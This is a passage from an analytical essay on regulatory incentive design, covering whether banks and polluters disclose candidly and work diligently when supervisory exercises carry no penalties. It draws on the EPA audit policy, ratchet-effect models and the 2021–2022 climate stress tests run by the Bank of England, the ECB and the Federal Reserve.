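An invented example shows how a bank might reach the same decision. Checking its loans for a particular weakness would cost £1 million, and there is a one-in-five chance that the weakness exists. If it does, finding it early would save the bank £15 million, so the check is worth £3 million on average. But the weakness would also cost the bank £50 million if the supervisor learned of it. The supervisor has a 10% chance of discovering it without a written record from the bank and a 40% chance with one.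 Checking therefore adds an expected penalty of 0.2 × 0.3 × £50 million, or £3 million. With the £1 million for the work, the total cost is £4 million, which is more than the check is worth, so the bank does not carry it out.

Asked about the weakness, this bank can truthfully answer that it knows of none. Its candour is complete, and the supervisor learns nothing.

If the supervisor could remove the penalty altogether, the bank would run the check, because it would cost £1 million and be worth £3 million. But the promise usually covers only one exercise, and the bank will still know what it found after that exercise ends. A weakness it discovers for an exploratory exercise this year may come up in an ordinary inspection next year, or in a lawsuit that the supervisor has no power to prevent. If the expected penalty is still more than £2 million despite the promise, the bank will not run the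 check.

Pfaff and Sanchirico proposed making fines depend on how hard a firm had investigated, which would reward the search separately from its findings.

### What polluters disclosed

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried partial protection instead. Its fines have an economic benefit component, which takes back what a firm saved by breaking the rules, and a gravity component, which punishes the firm. Under the Audit Policy of 1995, the EPA waives the whole gravity component if a firm discovers a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly, corrects it within 60 days and meets several other conditions. The firm must still pay back its savings.

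The EPA considered the policy a success. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. Pfaff and Sanchirico coded 137 disclosure cases from 1994 to 1999, covering about 3,400 violations, and compared them with violations the EPA had found through its standard enforcement.

Failures to report or to keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations but 17.0% of the others. The telephone company GTE, for example, disclosed 511 failures to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. The average proposed fine, before any reduction, was $5,674 for a disclosed violation and $17,800 for one in the EPA's standard administrative cases.

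Firms would produce this pattern if they checked their paperwork but avoided testing their chimney emissions. They would also produce it if they knew about serious emissions and kept quiet, and Pfaff and Sanchirico show that the design of the fine gave them a reason to do so. Let *F* be the total fine, *x* the punitive share, which disclosure removes, and *p* the chance that the EPA finds an undisclosed violation. A firm that discloses pays *F*(1 − *x*), while one that stays silent pays *pF* on average. Disclosure is cheaper when *p* is greater than 1 − *x*.

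The punitive component of GTE's fine was $2.38 million, or 98% of the total, against savings of $52,264, so disclosure made sense if the chance of detection was above about 2%. If a factory has saved a large sum by not replacing its filters, and those savings make up half its fine, disclosure is worthwhile only when the chance of detection exceeds 50%. The threshold depends on the share of the fine that consists of savings, not on the size of the fine.

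Pfaff and Sanchirico consider several other explanations. Paperwork may be cheaper to check than emissions. Admitting to illegal emissions can invite private lawsuits, and some firms may have offered the EPA trivial violations to draw its attention away from grave ones. A firm might also find a serious violation, correct it and tell nobody, a good outcome that would never appear in the data. The comparison probably exaggerates the contrast, because the EPA chooses what its inspectors look for, and paperwork may account for much more than 17% of all violations. The study is good evidence that partial protection brought in mostly minor admissions, but it cannot show how much of this was due to firms choosing to stay ignorant of their violations.

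The mix of disclosed violations has since changed somewhat. According to the National Law Review, more than 10,000 entities have disclosed violations at nearly 28,000 facilities since 1995, and about 55% of the violations were of the law on notifying authorities about hazardous chemicals, compared with 72% in Pfaff and Sanchirico's sample. The Clean Air Act's share rose from almost nothing to 17%, although firms can also break that law through poor record-keeping.

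### Disclosure under threat

If firms search harder for violations when the regulator is watching them closely, they should disclose more after inspections. Short and Toffel tested this in *Coerced Confessions* (2008), using data on the Audit Policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced enforcement, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. The same facilities therefore seem to have responded to both enforcement, which fits the effort claim, and immunity, which fits the candour claim.

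Stafford (2007), in *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing*, also found more disclosure at facilities that inspectors visited often. *Corporate self policing and the environment* found no sign that inspections or enforcement increased disclosure. It compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 that had not used it but that regulators had caught in the same period. Companies that regulators have caught will often have been inspected, so this comparison is poor for detecting an effect of inspections.

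The threat need not be heavy. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or else* describes research by Short and Toffel in which monitoring by regulators did more than their threats to make firms keep promises to police themselves. A supervisor that drops capital charges but still reads submissions closely may therefore keep much of the pressure on firms.

Polluters resemble supervised banks more closely than pupils do, because they are organisations that deal with the same regulator for years, and the information they hold is expensive to gather and awkward to have. But polluters chose what to disclose, whereas a bank in an exploratory exercise has to answer the supervisor's questions and cannot report on a different subject instead. Polluters were also reporting that they had broken the law, whereas a bank that expects large flood losses has usually broken no law.

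The evidence closest to banking comes from *The Tone from Above* (2018), in which Van Duin, Dekker and colleagues describe an experiment with the Dutch markets authority. The authority requires about 7,000 financial intermediaries to complete a detailed self-assessment each year. Some firms received strict letters of instruction, while others received friendlier letters that offered help and mentioned goals the firms shared with the authority. The researchers then measured how complete and precise the answers were, and whether firms answered optional questions.

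Before collecting the data, Van Duin and colleagues registered their prediction that the friendly letters would improve reporting. The letters made it worse, except at firms with a long-term outlook. They had reasoned that firms with short horizons might take friendliness as a sign of weak enforcement and do less. They also point out that a truthful report can still be minimal, with rough figures and the optional questions left blank.

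The experiment makes it more plausible that supervised financial firms make little effort without stakes, because some of them did poorer work after receiving letters that changed the authority's tone but not its powers. It did not test a promise of no consequences, which would be a much stronger signal.

### What a firm gains anyway

Defenders of exploratory exercises reply that firms have other reasons to do the work. A bank that has never modelled flood risk may value the supervisor's feedback, particularly a comparison with other banks, which no consultant could provide. The bank also has to deal with the same supervisor next year, so it benefits from being seen as helpful.

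Environmental regulators do seem to reward such a reputation. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that regulators took voluntary disclosure as a sign of effective self-policing and shifted enforcement towards other firms. The firms that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing later improved their compliance and environmental performance, so the lighter treatment appears to have been deserved. Stafford also found that facilities which policed themselves had fewer inspections afterwards, but noted that some may have disclosed for that reason.

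This is a good reply to the claim that effort falls to nothing without formal consequences. How much effort a firm makes for its reputation depends on what the supervisor notices. If regulators are impressed by the number of disclosures, a firm can earn their goodwill with several hundred battery notices. If a supervisor thinks better of banks with low projected losses, its good opinion is one of the stakes, and banks again have a reason to game the result. A bank will work for feedback only if it wants to know the answer, and a bank that expects to sell its coastal mortgages within three years may not.

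### Candour and effort in one model

The earlier calculation multiplied the share of weaknesses that a bank finds by the share of those that it reports to get the share that the supervisor learns of. A small model lets both shares depend on the stakes. The model is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from data.

Let *s* now stand for the stakes, from 0, when nothing depends on the result, to 1, when the supervisor attaches every consequence it can. Candour, the share reported, is 1 − *s*. Effort, measured by the share found, is *b* + *rs*, where *b* is the effort the firm makes with nothing at stake and *r* is now the extra effort that full stakes would produce. Multiplying the two gives what the supervisor learns:

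useful information = (1 − *s*)(*b* + *rs*)

The table applies this to two imaginary banks. The reluctant bank does little unless something depends on the result (*b* = 0.2, *r* = 0.8). The willing bank does most of the work anyway (*b* = 0.8, *r* = 0.2).

| Stakes | Candour | Effort, reluctant bank | Information, reluctant bank | Effort, willing bank | Information, willing bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
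| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.288 | 0.84 | 0.672 |
| 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.875 | 0.547 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.272 | 0.92 | 0.368 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.168 | 0.96 | 0.192 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The supervisor learns most from the reluctant bank when stakes are 0.375, because the bank then finds half its weaknesses and reports five-eighths of those. With stakes above 0.75, the supervisor would learn less than with none. For the willing bank, any stakes reduce what the supervisor learns.

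If the stakes rise from zero to 0.01, the bank finds an extra 0.01*r* of its weaknesses and, being almost fully candid, reports nearly all of them. But it also starts to conceal 0.01 of the share *b* that it was already finding. The supervisor gains from this small increase only if *r* is greater than *b*.

Multiplying out the formula gives the same rule for larger steps:

useful information = *b* + (*r* − *b*)*s* − *rs*²

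If *b* is at least as large as *r*, and *r* is positive, raising *s* can only reduce the total, so zero stakes is best. If *b* is smaller than *r*, the total rises until *s* = (*r* − *b*)/(2*r*) and then falls. This best value of *s* is never above one half, even for a bank that would do nothing unprompted.

*b* is high when a bank needs the analysis for its own lending decisions, already has the data, or wants the feedback. *r* is high when the bank has capable people who are busy with other work and would move to the exercise if the result mattered. *r* is low when nobody has the data, or when the firm already works as hard as it can, like the Shanghai pupils. Chosen ignorance also lowers *r*, because higher stakes give a firm more reason not to look. If this effect is strong enough, *r* is negative, and zero stakes is best whatever *b* is.

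The experiment with American pupils is weaker support for stakes than it appears. The money raised their scores by about a seventh. If scores measured effort and $25 counted as full stakes, *r* would be only a seventh of *b*, and zero stakes would be clearly better under the rule. Neither assumption is right, since scores also depend on ability and $25 is a modest sum. Still, evidence that stakes increase effort shows only that *r* is above zero, and attaching stakes is justified only if *r* is above *b*.

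The model's assumption that full stakes destroy all candour is too pessimistic. Banks' projections in ordinary European stress tests have been fairly accurate, so some candour evidently survives. If full stakes removed only half of a bank's candour, the supervisor would lose half as much from the first small increase in stakes, and some stakes would be worthwhile whenever *r* exceeded half of *b*.

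A supervisor also tends to set the same stakes for every bank in an exercise. With one reluctant and one willing bank, the information from both adds up to (1 − *s*)(1 + *s*), or 1 − *s*², which is highest when the stakes, *s*, are zero. The supervisor would then accept a poor submission from the reluctant bank to avoid spoiling the good one from the willing bank. It might reasonably set some stakes if the reluctant bank is much larger.

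## Whether firms believe that nothing will follow

A bank responds to the consequences it expects, and it may not believe a supervisor who announces that there will be none. The calculations above leave this out because they assume that the supervisor sets the stakes. A bank that suspects its answers will count later has a reason to hide bad news, which weakens the candour claim, and a reason to take the exercise seriously, which weakens the effort claim.

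Suppose a bank thinks there is a 40% chance that the supervisor will attach full consequences after all, and behaves as if the stakes were 0.4. In the model above, this doubt about the promise would raise what the supervisor learns from the reluctant bank from 0.2 to 0.312, but lower what it learns from the willing bank from 0.8 to 0.528.

Doubt about the promise of no consequences can also lead a bank to avoid learning about its own weaknesses, which that calculation leaves out. Its thin submission would look much like one from a bank that fully believed the promise and saw no point in doing the work.

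### The ratchet effect

Economists first studied this problem in planned economies. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, observed that planners almost everywhere use this year's performance to help set next year's target. An enterprise that does well therefore earns more now but faces a harder target later. Suppose a factory earns one rouble for each tonne above its target. It beats the target by 20 tonnes, and its target then rises permanently by 10 tonnes. The factory gains 20 roubles this year but loses 10 in each later year, so after three more years it is worse off than if it had held back.

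The enterprise in Weitzman's model knows in advance how its target will respond to its performance. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, assumed instead that the planner cannot commit to how it will revise the scheme. Their planner pays a firm for its output over two periods without knowing whether the firm is efficient. If an efficient firm produces a lot in the first period, it reveals its efficiency, and the planner then sets terms that leave it no profit in the second. If the firm imitates an inefficient one, it gives up some profit in the first period but keeps the chance of profit in the second.

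An efficient firm's choice depends on how much it would cost to imitate an inefficient one in the first period. It reveals its efficiency if that cost exceeds the discounted profit it could make in the second period from a planner convinced that it was inefficient. It hides its efficiency if the cost is below the smaller discounted profit it could make from a planner who had learned nothing. Between those two values, it reveals its efficiency with some probability. The planner can encourage honesty by paying a more generous bonus in the first period than it would if there were no second.

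The 1983 version of the paper suggests applications outside central planning, including regulated industries, where the regulator cuts firms' prices once the firms prove efficient, and car makers subject to emissions rules. A manufacturer that easily meets one limit might invite a stricter one.

People do behave this way in the laboratory. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, by Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, found substantial ratchet effects among participants on performance pay, but these nearly vanished when the researchers introduced labour market competition. A bank cannot easily switch supervisors, so its position is closer to the version without competition. Evidence from real workplaces is less secure, because Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020) showed in *The Ratchet Effect* that the tests in earlier research can detect a ratchet effect where none exists.

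The problem is worse in an exploratory exercise than in the factory. The factory gives up a bonus when it conceals its capacity, so it has some reason to reveal it. A bank that conceals a loss in an exploratory exercise gives up no reward, because the supervisor has removed the rewards along with the penalties. Even a small expected disadvantage later can therefore be enough to make the bank conceal the loss.

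### When a bank stays silent

Suppose a bank has found a loss and must decide whether to admit it. The supervisor has promised not to impose a charge, so silence saves the bank nothing today. But if the supervisor bases a rule on the admission next year, the bank will pay £5 million. If the bank is certain that the rule will follow and has no other reason to be frank, it stays silent. If it is certain that no rule will follow, it is indifferent, and even a slight preference for honesty will lead it to admit the loss.

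Most banks will be somewhere in between. Let *q* be the chance, in the bank's opinion, that the supervisor will use the admission, and let *h* be the cost of hiding the loss, such as the trouble of persuading an analyst to drop it. If the bank discounts future costs at 10% a year, £5 million next year is worth about £4.5 million today. The bank stays silent when

4.5*q* > *h*

With *h* at £1 million, the bank stays silent if it thinks the chance of later use is above about 22%. The table keeps *h* at that value and varies what the bank expects.

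| What the bank expects | Cost of admitting, in today's money | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| A charge now, as in an ordinary test | £5 million | Stays silent |
| A charge next year, for certain | £4.5 million | Stays silent |
| A 50% chance of a charge next year | £2.3 million | Stays silent |
| A 10% chance of a charge next year | £0.5 million | Admits the loss |
| A charge in ten years, for certain | £1.9 million | Stays silent |
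| A 50% chance of a charge in ten years | £1.0 million (just under) | Admits the loss, narrowly |
| A rule next year based on the average of seven equal banks | £0.6 million | Admits the loss |

A promise that only postpones the charge by a year leaves nine-tenths of the original stake. A long delay helps more, particularly if the managers who sign the submission expect to have changed jobs by then, but those managers also have less reason to make an effort.

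The last row concerns a rule that applies to every bank. Each of the seven banks has only a seventh of the weight in the average, so a bank gains little by staying silent alone. It should worry much more about a demand aimed at it alone than about a general rule. It might even welcome a strict general rule if it has few coastal mortgages and its rivals have many. This reasoning fails if the banks act together, for example by agreeing on a convenient method through a trade association.

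### The promises as worded

The Bank of England gave two versions of its promise in its June 2021 description of the CBES. In the main text, it said it would not use the exercise to "set" capital requirements. In a box comparing the CBES with the annual solvency test, it promised not to use the exercise to "inform" them either. The second promise is much stronger, because an exercise can inform a requirement without setting it.

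By May 2022 only the weaker version remained. The Bank of England now wrote that the exercise and its other scenario work "could help inform future work on regulatory capital requirements". It also planned to publish further material on capital that would draw on the CBES findings. Taken literally, this contradicts the box. The Bank could fairly reply that the box concerned each participant's own requirement, while the later passage concerned capital across the whole system. But a bank preparing its submission in 2021 could not have known that the Bank would make this distinction, and a system-wide increase would raise that bank's own requirement too.

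Sam Woods, who headed the Bank's supervisory arm, was more frank on the day the results came out. In *Climate capital*, Woods (2022) said that the CBES "clearly sheds light" on the debate about capital requirements, and that the response would "of course have been quite different" if the results had suggested a fundamental threat to the firms' solvency. He also asked whether supervisors might need to use capital as an incentive if firms were too slow to build their capabilities.

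No sensible supervisor would ignore evidence that large banks were heading for insolvency, even after promising that an exercise would carry no consequences. The promise is therefore least reliable for the banks with the worst news, whose candour matters most. Banks with modest losses can rely on it, but they have little to hide.

From the start, some outsiders took the promise to be temporary. Insurance Journal (2021) reported at the launch that the Bank would not use the results to determine capital requirements "for now". The Bank of England (2021) did not use those words in its news release that day, but it did mention that submissions might inform its future supervisory approach.

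The ECB promised less and was more open about it. In January 2022, before banks submitted anything, it told them that the test could affect their capital requirements indirectly, through SREP scores. Its FAQ limits even the assurance about Pillar 2 guidance to 2022. Finland's financial supervisor, Finanssivalvonta, later used similar language in its *Annual Report 2022*, which says the results did "not yet" have a direct impact on capital guidance.

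Some banks did face indirect consequences. In November the ECB (2022) announced that its climate exercises that year had affected the SREP scores of a small number of banks, and that it had imposed binding qualitative requirements on more than 30. The announcement covers a wide review of banks' climate risk management and several inspections as well as the stress test, so it does not establish that any bank faced consequences for its stress-test answers. The ECB had not broken any promise, but a bank that remembered only the phrase "no direct capital implications" would have been too relaxed, and it will probably read the terms more carefully the next time it takes part in such an exercise.

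### What banks seem to have expected

There is little direct evidence of whether banks believed that nothing would follow. The most useful source is *AFME Overview of the Key Learnings by Industry* (Usherwood and Liesegang, 2022), a survey by the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which lobbies for large banks. The survey collected anonymous answers from 12 banks in July 2022, after the exercise had ended.

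The banks welcomed the exercise as a chance to learn but complained about how the ECB had handled the results. They felt that its announcement dwelt on their shortcomings, which did not quite fit a learning exercise. They also objected that the ECB had used quantitative figures in its scoring after describing the assessment as qualitative. If they were right, the ECB had used their numbers in at least one way they had not expected.

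Other answers suggest that banks were thinking about later rules. When asked whether the test should cover unexpected losses, which capital requirements are meant to absorb, 64% thought it was too early, mainly because their methods were immature. Some respondents warned that labelling certain industries as the most polluting could pre-empt a separate regulatory debate about classifying polluting activities. According to the survey, the results were also not sound enough to support decisions on capital.

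That conclusion may well be correct, but a bank lobby group would have reason to draw it either way. More importantly, the survey had no question about how likely banks had thought the ECB was to use their answers, or whether this had changed what they submitted. Complaints made in July are poor evidence of what banks expected in March. A supervisor could learn more by having an independent body ask banks about this in an anonymous survey before the deadline.

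### When banks supply the data for their own rules

In the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, supervisors and central banks from the main financial centres agree minimum standards for international banks. Before the Committee completes a new capital rule, it asks banks to calculate what the draft would require of them. These quantitative impact studies impose no charge on the banks that take part, but their purpose is to help the Committee calibrate a rule that those banks will have to obey. Nobody has promised the banks anything, but they otherwise face the same situation as in the two-period example, with no cost now and a possible cost later.

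Whether a bank would want to overstate or understate its figures depends on how the Committee will use them. When the Committee agreed the Basel II rules in 2004, it wanted to keep total capital in the banking system roughly unchanged. Using data from its third impact study, it estimated that this would require multiplying the capital requirements of banks that used their own risk estimates by 1.06.

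Suppose banks hold £100 billion under the old rules and would need £94 billion under the draft. If they report this truthfully, the Committee multiplies the draft requirements by about 1.06 to restore the total. If they report £98 billion instead, it multiplies by only 1.02, and they end up holding about £96 billion. Banks therefore gain by exaggerating how much the new rule would require them to hold, whereas in an ordinary stress test they gain by making their risks look small.

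A single bank gains very little by overstating its figure. If one of a hundred equal banks overstates by 10%, the reported total rises by 0.1%, and the multiplier and the bank's own requirement each fall by about 0.1%. Its staff may reasonably decide that neither exaggerating nor calculating carefully is worth the trouble.

An American impact study in 2004 and 2005 suggests that banks did not always skew their answers to get a lenient rule. Figures from 26 institutions implied that their total minimum capital would fall by about 15% under the new rules, with large differences between banks. Alarmed regulators postponed the rules and added safeguards against a steep fall. Banks that wanted a lenient rule would have done better to report a smaller drop. They may have been candid, or each may have thought that its own answer hardly mattered. They may also have run the optimistic models they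 hoped to use once the rule was in force, in which case the figures were low because the banks were gaming the study for a different purpose.

### What makes a promise credible

The planner in the ratchet model would always do at least as well by committing in advance, because it could commit to whatever it would have done anyway. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) consider why planners still fail to commit. A planner who can design a scheme can usually change it, and a successor may not feel bound by it. Writing a plan that covers everything the planner might later learn also takes a lot of work. These reasons also apply to supervisors, who may take ten years to turn an exploratory exercise into a rule.

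A law can bind a regulator's successor in a way that an announcement cannot. Denmark's 2001 law barred prosecutions based on aviation safety reports, so a new head of the aviation authority could not change the policy alone. The Bank of England and the ECB made their promises only as announced policy. The ECB's legal position also made a complete promise harder, because its climate exercise also served as its compulsory annual stress test, which is part of the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP).

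Even a law needs exceptions. The aviation schemes exclude accidents and crimes, and a bank supervisor would need to be free to act if it found a bank close to failure. It would do better to define that exception narrowly before banks make their submissions than to mention it in a speech afterwards.

Another option is to separate the people who receive the information from those who impose penalties, as in American aviation, where NASA receives it. The ECB did nearly the reverse. It said that the teams supervising each bank would consider the climate findings alongside every other risk when they carried out the SREP. Yet the banks in the AFME survey wanted their own supervisory teams to be more involved in the exercise, and wanted those teams, rather than a central communications team, to answer their questions. These banks seem to have cared more about dealing with someone who understood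 their business than about keeping their answers from the people who score them. They may also have thought those people would see the answers anyway.

Anonymity would give stronger protection against individual penalties. An independent body could collect the submissions, remove the names and pass on only the combined results. But the supervisor could not then question a bank's figures or give it individual feedback, which is one of the main reasons for a bank to make an effort when nothing else depends on the result. The supervisor could also still use the combined results to make a rule for all banks. The CBES and the ECB test published only aggregate results, so supervisors could see individual banks' results but investors could not.

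A supervisor without any of these safeguards has to rely on its record. Suppose that frank answers are worth *V* to it in each exercise, that it runs one every two years, and that a single breach would end candour permanently. At a discount rate of 10% a year, all future exercises are worth about 4.8*V*. The supervisor keeps its promise only if the one-off gain from breaking it is smaller than that. A supervisor that plans no further exercises has nothing to lose by breaking its promise. Neither the Bank of England nor the ECB had run a comparable climate exercise for banks before those of 2021 and 2022, so banks had to judge the promises from their other dealings with the same supervisors.

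A supervisor can build a good record only if banks can also tell whether it kept its word. If the ECB had promised that no bank's capital requirement would change by any fixed amount because of the test, a bank could have checked. Instead the ECB combined the findings with those of its wider climate review in a "qualitative and non-mechanistic way" and gave climate risk no separate score. A bank whose requirement rose the following year could not know whether its climate answers had contributed, so the ECB may have earned no trust even if it kept its promise.

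## What bank exercises without capital consequences produced

Supervisors have published a fair amount about the quality of banks' submissions. The kind of error in a submission, though not its size, can help show whether the bank concealed losses, made little effort or had to use methods too new for anyone to apply well. Concealment should mostly produce errors that make a bank look safer. Low effort should produce mistakes that any competent analyst with enough time would have avoided. New methods should cause even diligent banks to struggle, mainly with the unfamiliar parts of the work.

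### Thirty years of losses in the CBES

Banks in the CBES projected their largest losses for the scenario in which governments act late and abruptly. Climate risks more than doubled their loan losses over the thirty years, adding about £110 billion. The Bank of England concluded from the projections that banks and insurers could bear the cost of moving to a low-carbon economy without much damage to their capital, but that conclusion depends on how reliable the firms' submissions were.

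Individual banks' estimates varied widely, with the highest total loss rate on corporate lending about twice the lowest. But banks lend to different companies, so a fairer comparison covers only companies that borrowed from more than one participant, which accounted for about a fifth of the banks' most significant corporate lending. For the same company, the average gap was tenfold, as mentioned above. The totals were closer together, presumably because a bank's high and low estimates partly cancel out across many customers.

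Bank of England staff also recalculated these losses using the lowest, and then the highest, loss rate that any bank had submitted for each shared customer. In the early-action scenario, every £100 million of submitted losses would have become £21 million with the lowest rates and £231 million with the highest.

Some of this disagreement was legitimate. Banks held different views on whether customers would carry out their plans to cut emissions, they had made different types of loan to the same customer, and the Bank had deliberately let them choose their own methods. Concealment does not explain the spread well, because it would produce disagreement only if some banks shaded their figures more than others. Plosser and Santos found that pattern in ordinary reporting, where the banks with the least capital gave the lowest estimates. The Bank published only ranges and totals for the CBES, so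 outsiders cannot check for the same pattern there.

Bank staff produced their own estimates for three parts of the scenario in which governments do nothing more:

| Part of the exercise | What firms submitted | Bank staff's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| UK insurance claims | Annual losses rise by about 50% | A rise up to four times as large, so that annual losses triple |
| Banks' corporate loans | Losses well below those in the other two scenarios | Loss rates 40% higher than submitted |
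| Life insurers' investments | A fall of about 15% in market value | Losses about 50% higher than submitted |

All three estimates exceed the submissions, which is consistent with firms having concealed losses. For insurance claims, however, a higher figure was likely from the start because staff deliberately chose more conservative assumptions to test how sensitive the results were. The 40% correction to corporate loans is more informative because it filled modelling gaps that the banks had acknowledged. A bank trying to hide losses would be unlikely to point out such gaps. Still, admitting that a model is incomplete is easier than submitting a larger loss, so the banks may not have reported every loss they knew of.

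Insurers relied heavily on models from outside suppliers, and a large proportion of insurers could not make those models match the floods and storms the Bank of England prescribed. Those that did adapt the models typically arrived at significantly higher losses. An insurer could therefore get a lower figure by running the standard model and doing no further work once it saw a mild result, and it would have nothing to conceal. The Bank attributed the difference largely to capability, which may well be right, but the same result would follow if some insurers had decided not to look further.

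Other failings had little to do with climate science. Banks struggled to assign their large corporate customers to industries consistently. Many insurers estimated the effect of lower profits on share prices with simple models that ignored companies' debts. If a company has assets of £100 million and debts of £60 million, a 10% fall in the value of its assets reduces the value of its shares from £40 million to £30 million, or by 25%. Low effort or haste seems a more likely explanation for these failings than the novelty of climate risk or concealment, because the effect of debt on share values is standard finance and a model that ignores it understates gains as well as losses. The Bank also thought that the banks' projections might have benefited from more consistent cross-checks.

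A separate exercise on lawsuits tested how well insurers knew their own contracts. The Bank of England described seven hypothetical climate cases, such as a claim that a company had mislabelled its products as environmentally friendly, and asked which policies would pay out. Several insurers had trouble finding and adding up the relevant policies by wording and industry, and many had never tried before. The task required no new science, but insurers couldn't sort thousands of policies quickly because they had put too little effort into organising their records in earlier years.

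Few banks had built their own climate models, and many depended on a small number of suppliers, which makes some apparently reassuring results harder to interpret. For example, banks and insurers identified broadly similar parts of Britain as most exposed to flooding. This suggests that both had done serious work, but they may also have agreed because they bought similar flood maps.

Some firms did more than the minimum. The Bank of England praised banks that sent pre-filled questionnaires to important customers, asked credit experts to review the results, and replaced model estimates that looked wrong for a particular customer with more conservative ones. Those banks raised their own projected losses when leaving them unchanged would have been easier, which suggests that at least some participants were candid.

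The Bank concluded that firms were making good progress in some respects but needed to do much more. It said the exercise had encouraged them to improve, and participants agreed. The UK Centre for Greening Finance and Investment's *Learning from CBES* (2023) describes a survey that the research centre ran with the Climate Financial Risk Forum, where regulators and firms share good practice. The survey drew on 37 respondents from 15 of the 18 participating firms and on 12 interviews. The researchers found strong evidence that firms had become more aware of climate risks and better at including them in risk management.

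The participants were judging their own work, though, and people who have spent months on a project rarely call it a waste of time. The survey also measured how much firms thought they had learned, not the quality of their submissions. Respondents reported less effect on how they dealt with clients, including data collection. This answer is more credible because it is unflattering to the firms. It also concerns the Bank's main complaint, the lack of information about customers. Asking every large borrower where its factories are is much harder than setting up a climate committee.

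### The ECB's climate test

The ECB's 2022 test had three parts. Banks answered a questionnaire about how they tested climate risks, and reported how much they earned from polluting industries and had lent to them. In the third part, only the more advanced banks, 41 of the 104, had to project losses.

About 60% of the 104 banks had no climate stress-testing framework at the end of 2021. That may have been an improvement, since a November 2021 ECB report found that only 13% of banks had begun to include climate risks in their regular stress tests. The ECB thought its test might have prompted some banks to act, but it warned that the questions had changed and the two figures were only roughly comparable.

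Among the banks that had a framework, about 40% ignored its results when setting their business strategy, and only 19% used them in deciding whom to lend to. Three-quarters let the same department build and check the framework. A bank that makes no use of an analysis has little reason of its own to do it well, so these answers suggest that many banks would make little effort if an exercise had no consequences.

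The 41 banks projected combined losses of about €70 billion from a sudden rise in carbon prices over three years, a drought and heatwave, and a flood. The ECB said that this figure "significantly understates the actual risk", for four reasons:

- The scenarios included no recession.
- The banks' data and models captured climate factors only crudely.
- The ECB added no adjustments of its own.
- The test covered only about a third of the banks' exposures.

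Of the reasons the total was low, only the weak data and models concern the quality of the banks' submissions. The ECB itself chose mild scenarios, a narrow scope and no adjustments. The ECB was right that the total was too low, but that is weak evidence that banks concealed losses or made little effort.

The ECB still checked the submissions in some detail, though less intrusively than in a regular test. Between March and the end of June 2022 it compared each bank's figures with those of its peers and went through three rounds of queries, sometimes requiring a bank to adjust its inputs, do more analysis or supply evidence. According to the ECB's press release on the results, *Banks must sharpen their focus on climate risk* (2022), the banks' original calculations were not changed. The main report shows that some banks did revise their inputs when the ECB told them to, so this must mean that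 the ECB did not overrule the banks' figures. In an ordinary test, by contrast, a bank knows that if it cannot defend a figure, the ECB may substitute a worse one.

In the test, the same banks projected losses over three years and over thirty, under the same promise about consequences. Their three-year projections responded to the scenario more sensibly. The ECB suggested this was because banks had adapted their existing models, which already covered about three years. In the thirty-year projections, the estimated chance that borrowers would default hardly differed between an orderly and a disorderly transition, except in mining. The longer projections were probably worse because the task was harder, since neither the stakes nor the banks' general diligence can easily explain the difference.

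But difficulty does not excuse the worst submissions. About 10% of the banks that supplied projections, or roughly four, used only ordinary economic variables and no climate factors. Another 10% did comparatively well. They used real data for large customers and sensible approximations for small ones, and they modelled several ways climate policy could affect a borrower. In every area it assessed, the ECB found some banks that had done satisfactory work, and these were not concentrated in particular countries or types of bank. No bank did everything well, but most of the separate tasks were evidently possible in 2022.

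In the flood scenario, the ECB told banks to assume that house prices would fall by 19% in areas of medium flood risk and by 45% in areas of high risk. A mortgage equal to 60% of a house's value would then equal about 74% of the reduced value in a medium-risk area and about 109% in a high-risk one. Yet the loan-to-value ratios that banks submitted did not always differ clearly between the two kinds of area, although working out the new ratio takes only one division. Either the banks had poor records of where the houses were, or they did not apply the prescribed falls carefully.

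Banks also gave much the same long-term strategy in all three thirty-year scenarios, usually to lend less to the most polluting industries. The scenarios were meant to show how banks' plans would change, so such similar answers suggest that many banks did not think the question through, though some may sincerely intend to cut this lending whatever governments decide.

Fewer than a quarter of the banks subtracted private insurance payments from their flood losses, although doing so would have made the losses smaller. This is evidence against concealment, because a bank that wanted to look safe would have claimed the deduction if it could. Many may have lacked the records to support it, which would again mean that their errors did not consistently favour them.

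The ECB gave each bank feedback comparing it with its peers, and began preparing guidance on good practice. A bank that had made little effort then knew how far behind it was, and that the ECB knew this too. This may improve the bank's next submission, but it also means the next exercise will have higher stakes than the first.

### Six American banks and a hurricane

The Federal Reserve's pilot gave participants unusual freedom to choose part of what they tested. Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo had to estimate how a severe hurricane in the north-eastern United States would affect their property loans, then choose a second disaster and a different region according to what mattered to their business. The pilot also covered how climate policy would affect loans to companies and on commercial property over ten years.

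According to the Federal Reserve's *Pilot Climate Scenario Analysis Exercise* (2024), most banks estimated the damage from several hazards across the country and chose the most damaging combination of hazard and region. They could have chosen a milder disaster if they had wanted small losses. For the compulsory hurricane, some banks drew storm paths through places where they had many loans. This was not a hard test of honesty, because the instructions pointed banks towards their larger exposures and the supervisor could see what they chose, but the behaviour matches what the candour claim predicts of banks with nothing at stake.

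The six banks also did some work that nobody required. Most tried to estimate at least one indirect effect of the disaster, such as higher local unemployment or more expensive building materials, while others skipped these effects or left them out of the formal submission. Some also studied in depth how their borrowers planned to cope with climate policy. The banks appear to have made some effort, though they are among the largest in the country and some had already taken part in similar exercises abroad.

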